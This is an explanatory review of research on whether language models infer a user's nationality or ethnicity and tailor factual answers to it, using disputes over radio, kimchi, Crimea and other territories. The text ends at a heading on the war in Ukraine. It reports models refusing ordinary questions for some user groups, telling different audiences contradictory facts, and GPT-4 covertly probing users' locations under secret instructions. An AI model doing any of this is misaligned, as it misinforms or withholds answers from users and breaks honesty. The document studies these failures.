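# Do language models infer a user's nationality or ethnicity and change factual claims to match?

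## What it means for an answer to depend on who is asking

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next. Many people use them like an encyclopedia, which has the same entry for every reader. But a language model writes each answer afresh, and the answer depends on all the text the model receives. That text usually contains hints about the user, called *cues*, such as a language, a dialect, a first name, a home town or a remark about a family holiday. An answer is *audience-dependent* when its factual content varies with who seems to be asking, even though the question stays the same.

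That definition covers both harmless and harmful variation in answers, including variation that isn't caused by the model guessing who the user is.

### One question, three users

"Who invented the radio?" is a useful example because at least three countries have a candidate, and each candidate has a real case.

Russia credits Alexander Popov, a physicist who taught at the navy's technical schools, with inventing radio. On 7 May 1895 he showed colleagues in St Petersburg a receiver for detecting lightning, which rang a bell when it picked up electromagnetic waves. A plaque from the engineering association IEEE, reproduced in ETHW's *Popov's Contribution to the Development of Wireless Communication, 1895*, credits him with sending signals up to 64 metres. The navy had made him sign a non-disclosure statement, which later hurt his claim. Since 1945, 7 May has been Radio Day in Russia.

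Italy's candidate is Guglielmo Marconi, who was sending messages over about half a mile by mid-1895, patented his equipment and built a company on it. He is the best-known candidate. But Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Popov* (2021) points out that his 1909 Nobel Prize was for the "development" of radio, not its invention.

The American claim that Nikola Tesla invented radio relies on a 1943 Supreme Court ruling. A National Park Service leaflet and a 1984 *New York Times* article both cite the ruling in Tesla's favour. In Mercurians' *Misreading the Supreme Court*, the electrical engineer A. David Wunsch examined the opinion and found that the court never decided who invented radio. The court invalidated most of Marconi's patent on tuning, and its opinion gave two pages to Tesla's work and twenty to that of the now largely forgotten John Stone Stone.

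Suppose three people ask the same model the question, and one seems Russian, one Italian and one American. The answers could differ in five ways. The wordings below are illustrations, not the output of any model.

| What differs | One user reads | Another user reads | Does the model tell them different things are true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is reversed | Popov invented the radio, before Marconi | Marconi invented the radio, before Popov | Yes |
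| A true fact comes forward or drops out | Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895 | Marconi won a Nobel Prize for his work on radio | Not in any one sentence, but the overall picture changes |
| The wording is loaded | The great Popov gave the world his receiver | Popov built a receiver | No, unless the loaded word is itself a claim |
| A settled fact becomes a dispute | The 1943 ruling did not decide who invented radio | Experts disagree on whether the 1943 ruling credited Tesla | Yes |
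| The model refuses | A full answer | An apology and a change of subject | No, but one user learns nothing |

Reversal is the plainest case, and at least one well-known example comes from outside the laboratory. In February 2025, South Korea's intelligence service said that the Chinese model DeepSeek gave kimchi's origin as Korea when asked in Korean and as China when asked in Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025). The agency is not a disinterested source, but Reuters corroborated the responses, as Yim reports in *DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data*.

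Omission is harder to judge, since every answer leaves something out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) use the term "soft censorship" for answers that silently drop or play down an important element, such as a description of Stalin that doesn't mention the accusations of genocide. They had no independent list of what an answer should contain, so they counted an element as missing when most of the models they tested mentioned it and one did not. This method is workable, but it cannot catch an omission that most models share.

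At some point an omission turns into a false claim. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models the radio question and twenty similar ones in twelve languages, and found that the language changed which names came up. They sort answers on a three-step scale. An answer may present the credit as open, name a main figure alongside a rival or a note of doubt, or give one name as settled fact. Only the last implies that no one else has a case. They also distinguish mentioning a claimant from endorsing him. A Russian user may be well served by hearing about Popov, as long as the answer also includes Marconi.

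Loaded wording can also go from adding praise to making a factual claim. The website of Russia's Naval Museum describes Popov as "outstanding" and as the "inventor of the wireless telegraph". "Outstanding" is only praise, but calling him the inventor settles the dispute in his favour. The IEEE plaque describes the same man and apparatus but uses the phrase "significant contribution", which leaves the dispute open.

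A user who gets a refusal can at least see that something is missing. Noels and colleagues distinguish error messages, stock denials and refusals that the model composes itself. They attribute the first two to a filter around the model and the last to its training. Refusals can also vary by user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus, now an old model, declined questions on topics such as nuclear power and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia. A model that answers correctly for some users and declines for others leaves the second group worse informed without giving anyone a false answer.

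### Settled facts, contested credit and values

How much a difference matters also depends on the question. "Do humans cause climate change?" has a settled answer, and *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) includes it among questions whose answers should not depend on the user. A model that answers yes to one group and no to another has misinformed one of them.

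In the radio question, people mostly agree on the dates and documents but disagree about which achievement counts as inventing radio. A model that told every user "Marconi" would be consistent but still one-sided. A better standard than consistency is that every user hears about the main rivals, whichever one the answer begins with.

Some questions are about values. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. An answer that shifts with the user's culture may be considerate or pandering, but it does not get a fact wrong. The shift becomes factual only if the model also changes, for example, its claims about alcohol and health.

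Real topics mix these types. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), models agreed almost perfectly across languages on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania, but they disagreed on questions tied to national narratives. Answers in Hungarian departed from the consensus on a question about demography, and answers in Russian did so on a question about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The radio question also includes a settled fact, what the court decided, which anyone can check in the 1943 opinion.

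The same question can mean different things to different users. Jin and colleagues ask what color a football is. The answer is brown for an American and usually black and white for a Briton, and both are right because "football" names a different object in each country. A model that adapts its answer here is correctly interpreting the question. "Kimchi" has no such difference in meaning, so this reason does not justify giving different users different answers about it.

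### What the model receives

A chat model gets all its information about the user from one long document, which the software around the model assembles before each reply. The document usually opens with a *system prompt*, instructions from the company running the product that the user normally does not see. Products with a memory feature add *memory entries*, short notes kept from earlier conversations. The messages of the current conversation follow, each labeled with who wrote it, and the new question comes last. The model's reply is a continuation of this document, so a name in a memory entry and an unusual spelling in the question are both text that makes some continuations more likely than others.

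Researchers plant cues in each of these places. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, vary a question about unexplained weight loss in four ways. They add a memory entry giving the user's name as Tyrone, add one describing the user as a Black male, rewrite the question in African American Vernacular English, or put a real user's earlier conversation in front of it. Kearney and colleagues use only earlier conversations, drawn from 8,011 real chats by 1,396 people, and add one factual question at the end of each. *PowerBench* (2026), which compares how often models refuse requests, gives the user's country in the system prompt.

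The entry reading "Black male" is a *stated identity*, meaning that someone has declared the group. The name and the dialect are weaker evidence, since many people who share them belong to other groups. The model would have to infer the group from them.

### Four routes from cue to answer

Suppose the model names Popov first. It may do so because the question was in Russian. Russian writing about radio mentions Popov often, and a question in Russian makes the model more likely to reproduce associations from that writing. Any change in factual content caused by the language of the question is a *language effect*, whether or not the model infers anything about the user. Guey and colleagues allow that their results may reflect only how often a name and an invention appear together in each language's training text. If so, the model would also mention Popov to an Italian student practising Russian.

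Topic and wording can have the same effect within a single language. Mentioning Radio Day in an English question makes the model more likely to answer Popov, whoever typed it. This makes some experiments hard to interpret. To signal a Black male user, for example, Tonneau and colleagues use earlier conversations, including one about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. If the model's next advice changes, the model may have inferred the user's race, or the talk of cars alone may have changed the answer. Across their whole experiment, answers varied more with the kind of cue than with the group it signaled, and they conclude that models respond to linguistic signals rather than to stable demographic categories.

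Most people imagine a model adapting its answer to the user in two steps. The model infers that the user is Russian, perhaps from dropped articles and a mention of a dacha, and then tailors its answer to a Russian. Jin and colleagues call this *implicit personalization*: inferring a user's background from unstated cues and fitting the answer to that inference. Both steps have to happen, since a model could have an accurate *user model*, meaning information about the user in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), without using it when answering.

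Finally, the user may say "I'm Russian", or a memory entry may record it. The model can then adapt without inferring anything. *IP-Dialog* (2025) also distinguishes implicit personalization from personalization based on explicit information, and *Tailored to you* (2026) builds this distinction into an experiment. Its system prompts contained summaries of users' earlier chats, with instructions to use that information and not to speculate further about the person. The paper leaves what it calls "second-order personalising", in which a model acts on its own guesses, to future work.

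A model can adapt its answer to a user's stated or inferred identity without flattering the user. *Sycophancy* refers only to shifting an answer toward what the user presumably believes or wants to hear. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, found that stating the user's nationality changed the responses considerably, but only rarely shifted them consistently toward the user's country.

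Only one of the four routes, implicit personalization, involves inferring who the user is and tailoring the answer to match. All four can produce the same sentence about Popov, so you cannot tell from the answer alone which route produced it. It is even harder to tell in ordinary conversations, because the cues appear together. Someone who writes in Russian may also have a Russian name, mention Radio Day and have a memory entry that gives Moscow as home. Kearney and colleagues have this problem with their real chats. They did not analyse which features of the conversations changed the answers, and they note that some users may have stated their identity outright.

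The distinction affects which fixes can work. Deleting a memory entry removes a stated identity but not a language effect. Teaching a model the facts may not help either if it already has them. In tests of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that the model's internal factual knowledge stayed highly stable when identity cues changed, but its answers did not.

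Even in the football example, the model may not be inferring the user's nationality. Jin and colleagues say the spelling "color" marks the user as American, so the model answers that the ball is brown. But American texts also use that spelling and describe brown footballs, so the association alone could produce the answer. The researchers compare replies to British and American spellings because they cannot directly set what the model believes about the user. They acknowledge that the model may infer a different background from the one they meant to signal, and that someone can write British English while living in an American culture.

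## How well models infer nationality and ethnicity from a conversation

A model must infer something about the user before it can tailor an answer through implicit personalization. Researchers measure this step either by asking the model to guess the user's background or by searching its activations for the information. Accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to worse than giving every user the same label, and much of the difference comes from how much the text reveals about the user.

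### What each cue reveals

When a memory entry states the user's group, the model doesn't have to infer it. Tonneau and colleagues found that other cues are much weaker. They asked models to label the user behind each of their prompts as Black, White or Unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a cue that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
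|---|---|---|
| Memory entry stating the group | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Memory entry giving a first name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| An earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A third model, OLMo-2 7B, recognised a user's identity only 65.1% of the time even when the user stated it. It never identified a user as Black from a prompt in African American Vernacular English, although the dialect changed its advice.

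A model can detect a cue and still score low if it rarely guesses. GPT-5.2 tends to answer "Unknown" when a prompt has no cue, while Llama and OLMo-2 answer "White" almost every time. "Unknown" is also a sensible answer when the only cue is a first name, so GPT-5.2's scores partly reflect how readily it guesses.

The most obvious cue to a user's nationality is the language of the question. A question in Korean narrows the likely countries to very few. One in Spanish leaves about twenty, and one in English could come from almost anywhere.

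Someone writing in a second language also tends to carry over habits from the first. For example, a Russian speaker may leave out "the" because Russian has no articles. Researchers call guessing a writer's first language from such traces *native-language identification*. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) tests GPT-4o and the newer Qwen3.6-Plus on this task, with nine languages and "Other" as the options. The researchers first mask all personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words, because a word like "Moscow" could reveal the answer without any evidence from the grammar. They also average the results over three orderings of the options, since models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Even a perfect score would not establish the writer's nationality, because a native Russian speaker may be a citizen of Kazakhstan, Israel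 or Germany.

Topics differ between groups of users, but the topic of a single chat is weak evidence of where its author lives. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, studied the same 8,011 real chats that Kearney and colleagues had used. Conversations about managing relationships were relatively more common among users in Africa. Users in the Americas were more likely than others to discuss abortion, but plenty of people elsewhere discuss it too.

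The strongest cue, a user explicitly stating their group, is also one of the least common. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that users very rarely do this in the chats they studied. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, also point out that some of the cues used in experiments are rare in real interactions.

### What models presume from a first name

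Chatbots often receive users' names. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common single memory entry. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) cites work from 2019 showing that language models associate names with race, religion and nationality.

Pawar and colleagues tested 900 first names, the 30 most popular on Facebook in each of 30 countries. They put "My name is [name]" in the system prompt, then asked about food, clothing and traditions without mentioning a country. A *judge model*, a language model that scores other models' answers, checked whether the main suggestion came from the culture associated with the name. Its labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 300 answers.

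Models suggest American, Italian or Chinese things to many users whatever their names, so the researchers subtracted this default:

presumption = share of culture-specific answers with the name − share without any name

The effect was strong for Japanese, Korean, Indian and Russian names, reaching 20 to 35 percentage points for the countries where it was largest. Names from Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines led to more generic answers. For Canada, Switzerland and Sweden, the effect was sometimes negative, meaning that users with local names got fewer local suggestions than users with no name.

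Many names belong to several countries, and models favour some of those countries heavily. For "Maria", the measured presumption was 11.5% for Mexico, 9.0% for Italy and 0.8% for Portugal. The researchers also asked models outright where names came from, first allowing several guesses and then only one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models listed Canada among several guesses but chose another country when allowed only one. The figure was 55% for British names and 20% for Italian ones. Choosing the United States for "Mark" is reasonable because far more Marks live there than in Canada, but a model that always chooses the most likely country will misidentify nearly every Canadian.

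The food and clothing answers depend on both whether the model infers nationality and whether it uses that inference. If a user with a Brazilian name gets a generic answer, the model may not have connected the name with Brazil, or it may have made the connection and not used it.

### Guessing from Reddit comments

Models infer personal details much better when they have more text and someone asks them to do it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal details, which included place of birth and current location but not ethnicity or nationality. GPT-4, the best model, got 85.5% of all details right, including 86.2% of locations and 92.7% of birthplaces. In one example from the paper, a user mentioned being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne,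 where this manoeuvre is common.

The birthplace figure covers only users whose birthplace a careful human reader could also work out. The researchers didn't know where the users were really born, so they inferred labels from the profiles and scored the models only on labels they were quite certain of. They could give a birthplace for just 50 of the 520 users, and 41 of those labels were certain enough to count. GPT-4 matched 38 of the 41. Its accuracy is unknown for the 90% of users who had no birthplace label.

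GPT-4 could also infer location from subtle clues. After commercial software removed the places, names, organisations and dates it could find in the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

In a further experiment, GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where users lived, along with their age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users. The chatbot got the location right 60.3% of the time.

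All of this shows what a model can infer when told to. A model asked about the radio has no such instruction and may never infer the user's nationality or ethnicity. Asking it afterwards doesn't show whether it did, since the request itself may prompt the inference. This is one reason to look at the model's activations.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. This list is the activation vector, written *h*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read an attribute, such as the user's nationality, from *h*. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

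score = w·h + b

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose *h* had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe for "this user is Russian" had weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) and a constant of −1. The score would be 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 1 = 1.2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this into a probability of about 77%.

Researchers train the probe on conversations whose users they can label as Russian or not. They record *h* for each conversation, and a program adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores fit the labels. The researchers then test the probe on other conversations.

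The result needs a baseline for comparison. If 73 of 100 users are white, a program that always answers "white" is right 73% of the time. A probe that beats this kind of baseline on new users shows that *h* contains information related to the attribute.

A probe that predicts nationality from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the label. If most of the Russian users in the training data talk about chess, a probe that detects chess will appear to detect nationality. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

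### Steering

To find out whether a direction in the activations affects answers, researchers change it and watch what happens. This is *steering*. They replace *h* with

h + αv

where *v* is a direction linked to the attribute, often the probe's own weights, and α sets how hard to push. If pushing toward "Russian" makes a model name Popov as the inventor of radio, that direction is able to change the answer.

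But a strong push can produce activations that would never occur in a real conversation, so the model may not rely on this direction in normal use. The direction may also include related ideas. A push toward "Russian user" could be partly a push toward Russian history, and then the model would mention Popov no matter who was asking.

### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used both methods on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now several generations old. They looked at age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not nationality or ethnicity. They trained their probes on synthetic conversations in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself played users of each type. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

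To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute and pushed the model toward opposite groups, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then matched each answer to a group. It was right in 93 to 100% of cases with the set of probes that steered better, and in 80 to 93% with the other set. The other set was slightly better at reading the attributes, so the direction that best reveals an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most affects the answer.

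In one case, steering changed a factual claim. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it responded that no direct flights were available.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed the four attributes beside the chat, with a confidence level for each, and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it. Eight were surprised that the model inferred anything about them at all or that its inferences were so accurate, and five found this uncomfortable. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Some participants suggested adding ethnicity to the dashboard.

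After six turns, the dashboard was right about 78% of the time on age, gender and education. All 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so answering "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because that answer was chosen using the group's demographics, which were not available to the probes. Even so, the 78% figure is weak evidence that the probes could tell real users apart.

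### How models represent ethnicity

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used probes to study race and ethnicity in three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their data included hospital notes, in which some sentences named the patient's race and others gave only a language or country, for example by mentioning that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

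The researchers trained separate probes on sentences that named a race and sentences that indicated it indirectly, then checked which words were closest to each probe's direction. For sentences that named a race, the words were mostly labels such as "Asian" and "African". For the indirect sentences, they were mostly places and nationalities, with Russia and Moscow near the "White" direction and Haiti and the Caribbean near the "Black" direction. Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these data, so a probe that seems to detect whiteness may be detecting a link to Russia instead.

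Hu and colleagues also asked all three models to choose a patient's race from the indirect sentences alone, which gave clues about language and country. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, while Qwen made 36 errors in total and Mistral made 21.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers reversed the activity of neurons (individual units in the network) that they had linked to particular groups. When they targeted neurons tied to explicit race labels, the usual wrong answer disappeared in all three models. At moderate strength, Qwen correctly classified all the cases it had previously got wrong, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. These neurons clearly affect the answer, but the prompt offered only three options, so a model that stops answering "Asian" can arrive at "White" by elimination. Stronger reversal degraded the results, and at the highest strength 63% of Qwen's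 answers were "Unknown".

The notes describe patients, not the person typing. They show how models connect languages, countries and ethnic labels. A model would need that knowledge to infer a user's ethnicity, but the notes don't show whether models apply it to users.

### Real conversations are harder

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how well a model could infer details about users from their real chats, comparing its answers with what the users had reported about themselves. They showed each chat to Kimi K2.6, a frontier model released in 2026, and asked it to choose one option in each of seven categories. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs. The F1 scores below amount to the percentage of correct answers in this set-up.

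| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the most common group | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Kimi did worse at identifying ethnicity than it would have by labeling every user white. It may still have learned something from the chats. If 73 of 100 users are white, a model that correctly identifies ten of the other 27 but mislabels fifteen white users scores 68 instead of 73, even though those ten correct answers may reflect real clues. But the researchers found that Kimi heavily favored the most common groups, and its score gives no reason to think it can reliably tell a user's ethnicity from one chat.

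It did better on English proficiency, where it only had to tell native from non-native speakers. That makes sense because every sentence a person types gives evidence of their English, whatever the subject. In one chat from the collection, the user asks "how can i open a portal to other dimension?" and then mentions "quantum physic". The missing article and missing "s" suggest a non-native writer, but not a particular country.

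The researchers also trained probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The attributes included region of birth, the study's closest attribute to nationality. Most probes beat their baselines slightly in some later layers. On a measure that gives small groups the same weight as large ones, the best scores were around 0.4 out of 1. When the researchers reduced the task to two groups of equal size, such as people born in Europe and people born in the Americas, the best scores for any attribute rose to about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to predict.

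These results are far below the 94 to 98% accuracy that Chen and colleagues reported. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the attributes and models differ, but synthetic conversations would inflate accuracy in any case. Chen and colleagues told the model writing the conversations to make sure that they reflected the user's gender, age or other attribute. A real user asking for help with an email isn't trying to convey any of these.

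A model playing a user draws on stereotypes, and the model under test has probably learned the same ones. LLaMa2Chat wrote some of the conversations later used to probe it. GPT-4 checked the conversations, but it may have accepted some because they fit a stereotype. The training and test conversations were also generated by the same process, so a probe could score highly by learning how these models portray a group without learning how its members write.

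The evidence from real chats is also limited. The chats were all in English, the users were paid participants, and Kimi was given only one conversation at a time, whereas a chatbot with a memory feature can collect clues over months. Kimi declined to answer for 530 of the 8,011 chats, mostly those on controversial topics, and it was not asked for the user's nationality.

The strongest models of late 2026 may read style much better than Kimi did. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the company behind 971 of 973 AI-written texts. Identifying a company is a different task from inferring nationality, and nearly all of the texts were longer than 500 words, far more than most people type into a chatbot. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the company for 99.1% of English opinion pieces by models from the "big three" AI companies, but for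 only 18.1% of those from eight others. If inferring nationality works similarly, a model could recognise writers from some countries very well and others poorly, and an average score would hide the difference.

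## How the language of the question changes the history a model tells

Researchers have measured how the language of a question changes answers about inventors, territorial disputes and the war in Ukraine. The change is sometimes as small as one extra name in a long answer, and sometimes large enough that speakers of two languages read opposite claims.

### Who gets named as an inventor

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues asked eleven models about 21 disputes over inventions and discoveries, including the one over the radio. They asked about each dispute both as an open question ("Who invented the radio?") and as a choice between two candidates, such as Popov and Marconi. With twelve languages, this came to 1,380 prompts. They sent each prompt to each model five times, without a system prompt, which gave them 75,896 answers to analyse.

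Five of the models were Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Seed 2.0 Lite, Qwen3.6-Plus, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.1. Five were American: GPT-5.3 Chat, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. The last was Mistral Small, from France.

The researchers linked each claimant to the main language of the country that champions the claim. They assigned Tesla to English, despite his Serbian origin, because his claim is mostly an American one. They then compared how often answers in that language named the claimant with how often answers in the other eleven languages did. The results for radio include two claimants who are little known abroad, the Indian physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose and the Brazilian priest Roberto Landell de Moura.

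| Claimant | Linked language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bose | Hindi | 36% | 29% |
| Landell de Moura | Portuguese | 56% | 51% |
| Tesla | English | 72% | 71% |
| Marconi | Italian | 100% | 98% |

Popov's gain of 37 percentage points is the largest in the study. The next largest, 19 points, is for Bi Sheng, who worked on movable type in China about four centuries before Gutenberg. Answers name him 98% of the time in Chinese and 79% in other languages. They name the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 81% of the time in Portuguese and 66% in other languages. The rates for the Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton hardly change, since nearly every answer names them in any language.

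Fame matters more than being English or American. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev and the German mathematician Gottfried Leibniz also appear in nearly every answer. Not every lesser-known claimant appears more often in answers in his own country's language. Nicolae Paulescu, Romania's candidate for the discovery of insulin, appears in 68% of Romanian answers and 69% of others. Carl Scheele, Sweden's candidate for the discovery of oxygen, appears in 86% of Swedish answers and 87% of others.

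Guey and colleagues summarise the effect with an odds ratio. The odds of naming someone are the share of answers that name the person divided by the share that don't. For Popov, the odds are 85/15, or about 5.7, in Russian and 48/52, or about 0.9, in other languages, so his odds ratio is about 6. Across all 49 main claimants, the ratio is 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43) after adjusting for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and how dominant and how heavily commemorated each claimant is.

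How much an odds ratio of 1.80 changes a claimant's share of answers depends on how often the name would otherwise appear. A claimant who would appear in half of the answers rises to 64%, while one who would appear in 95% rises only to 97%. On average, asking in the language linked to a claimant raises that claimant's share by 6.3 percentage points. The odds ratio is 3.01 for the open questions alone, which are closer to ordinary use because people who ask who invented the radio don't usually list the candidates.

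The dispute over who invented magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) served as a control. Its three main claimants, Raymond Damadian, Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield, are all linked to English. No other language in the study has its own candidate, so a national rivalry can't produce a language effect. Answers in English still named the three men 2 to 4 points more often than answers in other languages did, which Guey and colleagues describe as little or no effect. Those few points are a rough *noise floor*, the amount by which answers differ when nothing relevant has changed. The differences for Popov and Bi Sheng are far above it. Antonio Meucci, Italy's candidate for the telephone, gains 6 points in Italian, which is not clearly above it.

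### Being named is not being endorsed

None of these figures shows that a model takes Popov's side. Guey and colleagues counted a claimant as named wherever the name appeared, so an answer explaining that Popov did not invent the radio would count too. They also didn't record which claimant an answer favoured, so a Russian answer that leads with Popov looks the same in their data as one that mentions him in the last line.

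Only 4.6% of answers gave one name as settled fact, while 34.9% named a main figure alongside a rival or a note of doubt, and 60.5% left open who deserved the credit. For radio, just 0.8% gave a single name as fact. So Russian speakers usually read about a dispute that includes Popov, while about half the time speakers of other languages read about a dispute that leaves him out.

Answers that gave a single name as fact were much more common than average (4.6%) for insulin (23.6%), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%) and the airplane (10.0%), where a famous English-speaking claimant has less famous rivals. They were also more common when the question offered no candidates (11.2%) than when it offered two (3.1%). About four in five prompts offered candidates, so the average probably understates how often ordinary users get a single name.

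How often a model gave only a single name also varied widely, from 0.7% of the time for GLM-5.1 to 11.5% for Grok 4.3. Short answers have less room for rival names, but length doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3.6-Plus wrote some of the longest answers in the study and still gave a single name 10.3% of the time.

Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, coded the answers, but neither supplied the final codes for its own. They agreed on whether an answer named a given claimant in 98.4% of cases. A judge model might recognise Popov's name in Russian but miss it in Hindi script, which would create a false gain, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only claimants whose linked languages use the Latin alphabet. The odds ratio fell to 1.49. Part of the effect may therefore depend on script, but most claimants in that group didn't have a gain as large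 as Popov's to begin with.

The effect could arise because the Russian-language internet has more material about Popov. Guey and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by accounting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. In the analysis they used for this test, the odds ratio fell only from 1.59 to 1.50. It would have fallen to about 1 if article length fully explained the effect.

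This result rules out less than it seems to, because Wikipedia editors translate many articles, whereas schoolbooks, newspapers and forums probably differ much more between countries. Official commemoration can't fully explain the effect either. The effect is stronger for claimants with more stamps, statues and holidays, but Choe Yun-ui, Korea's candidate for inventor of movable type, has none that the researchers could confirm, and he still gains 11 points when the question is in Korean.

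### Whose land it is

Territorial disputes are a harder test than questions about inventors. An answer can name an extra inventor without contradicting anything, but each country's account of the past supports a territorial claim that excludes the others. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked models which country each one belonged to, in English and in the main language of every country with a claim. This made 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. In their opening example, a model assigns Ceuta, a Spanish-controlled city on the North African coast, to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic.

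To measure the effect, they looked at territories that one country clearly controls. They compared how often a model named that country when asked in its own language and when asked in a rival's language:

bias = (share in controller's language − share in rivals' languages) / share in rivals' languages

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in rivals' languages. Dividing the 13.7-point difference by 63.2 gives a bias score of about 22%. A model that ignored the language of the question would score zero. BLOOM-560M, a small open model, scored 115%.

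Some of GPT-4's inconsistency between languages probably comes from uncertainty about the answer rather than from national claims, since even in English it named the controlling country only 79.5% of the time. Li and colleagues also translated the questions with Google Translate, which they acknowledge handles some place names poorly in less common languages.

Their best-known case is Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. GPT-4 said Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. The instructions required it to choose one country, but it added a note each time, and the note in Russian mentioned that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. The language made no difference in two other disputes. GPT-4 said the Golan Heights belonged to Israel whether asked in Hebrew or Arabic, and that Taiwan belonged to the Republic of China whether asked in the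 traditional characters used in Taiwan or the simplified ones used on the mainland.

A short instruction could change the size of the effect. The bias rose to about 34% when the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with "As a citizen of" the country whose language they were using, and fell to about 10% when they told it to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper".

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) later reported the same kind of reversal in GPT-4o, in a case study of the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. GPT-4o gave the islands to China when asked in Chinese, and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog. Malaysia and the Philippines also claim islands there, so the answers in Malay and Tagalog didn't match those countries' claims. When the researchers supplied English documents with the question, GPT-4o answered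 Vietnam in Chinese too, even though most of the documents were neutral.

*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reused the territorial questions to test GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Its method, which has the model weigh arguments from retrieved documents, made GPT-4o's answers more consistent across languages than ordinary retrieval did.

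Romanian history has a similar pattern, since arguments about land are often about who lived there first. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Hungarian answers departed from the consensus on demography, a subject on which Hungary has a competing national account. Russian answers departed from it on whether Romanians descend without a break from the people of Roman Dacia, scoring 0.31 where full agreement would be 1, although Russia isn't the main rival in that argument. Like the Malay answers about the Spratlys, the Russian answers don't fit a simple rule that each language produces its own nation's account.

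### The war in Ukraine

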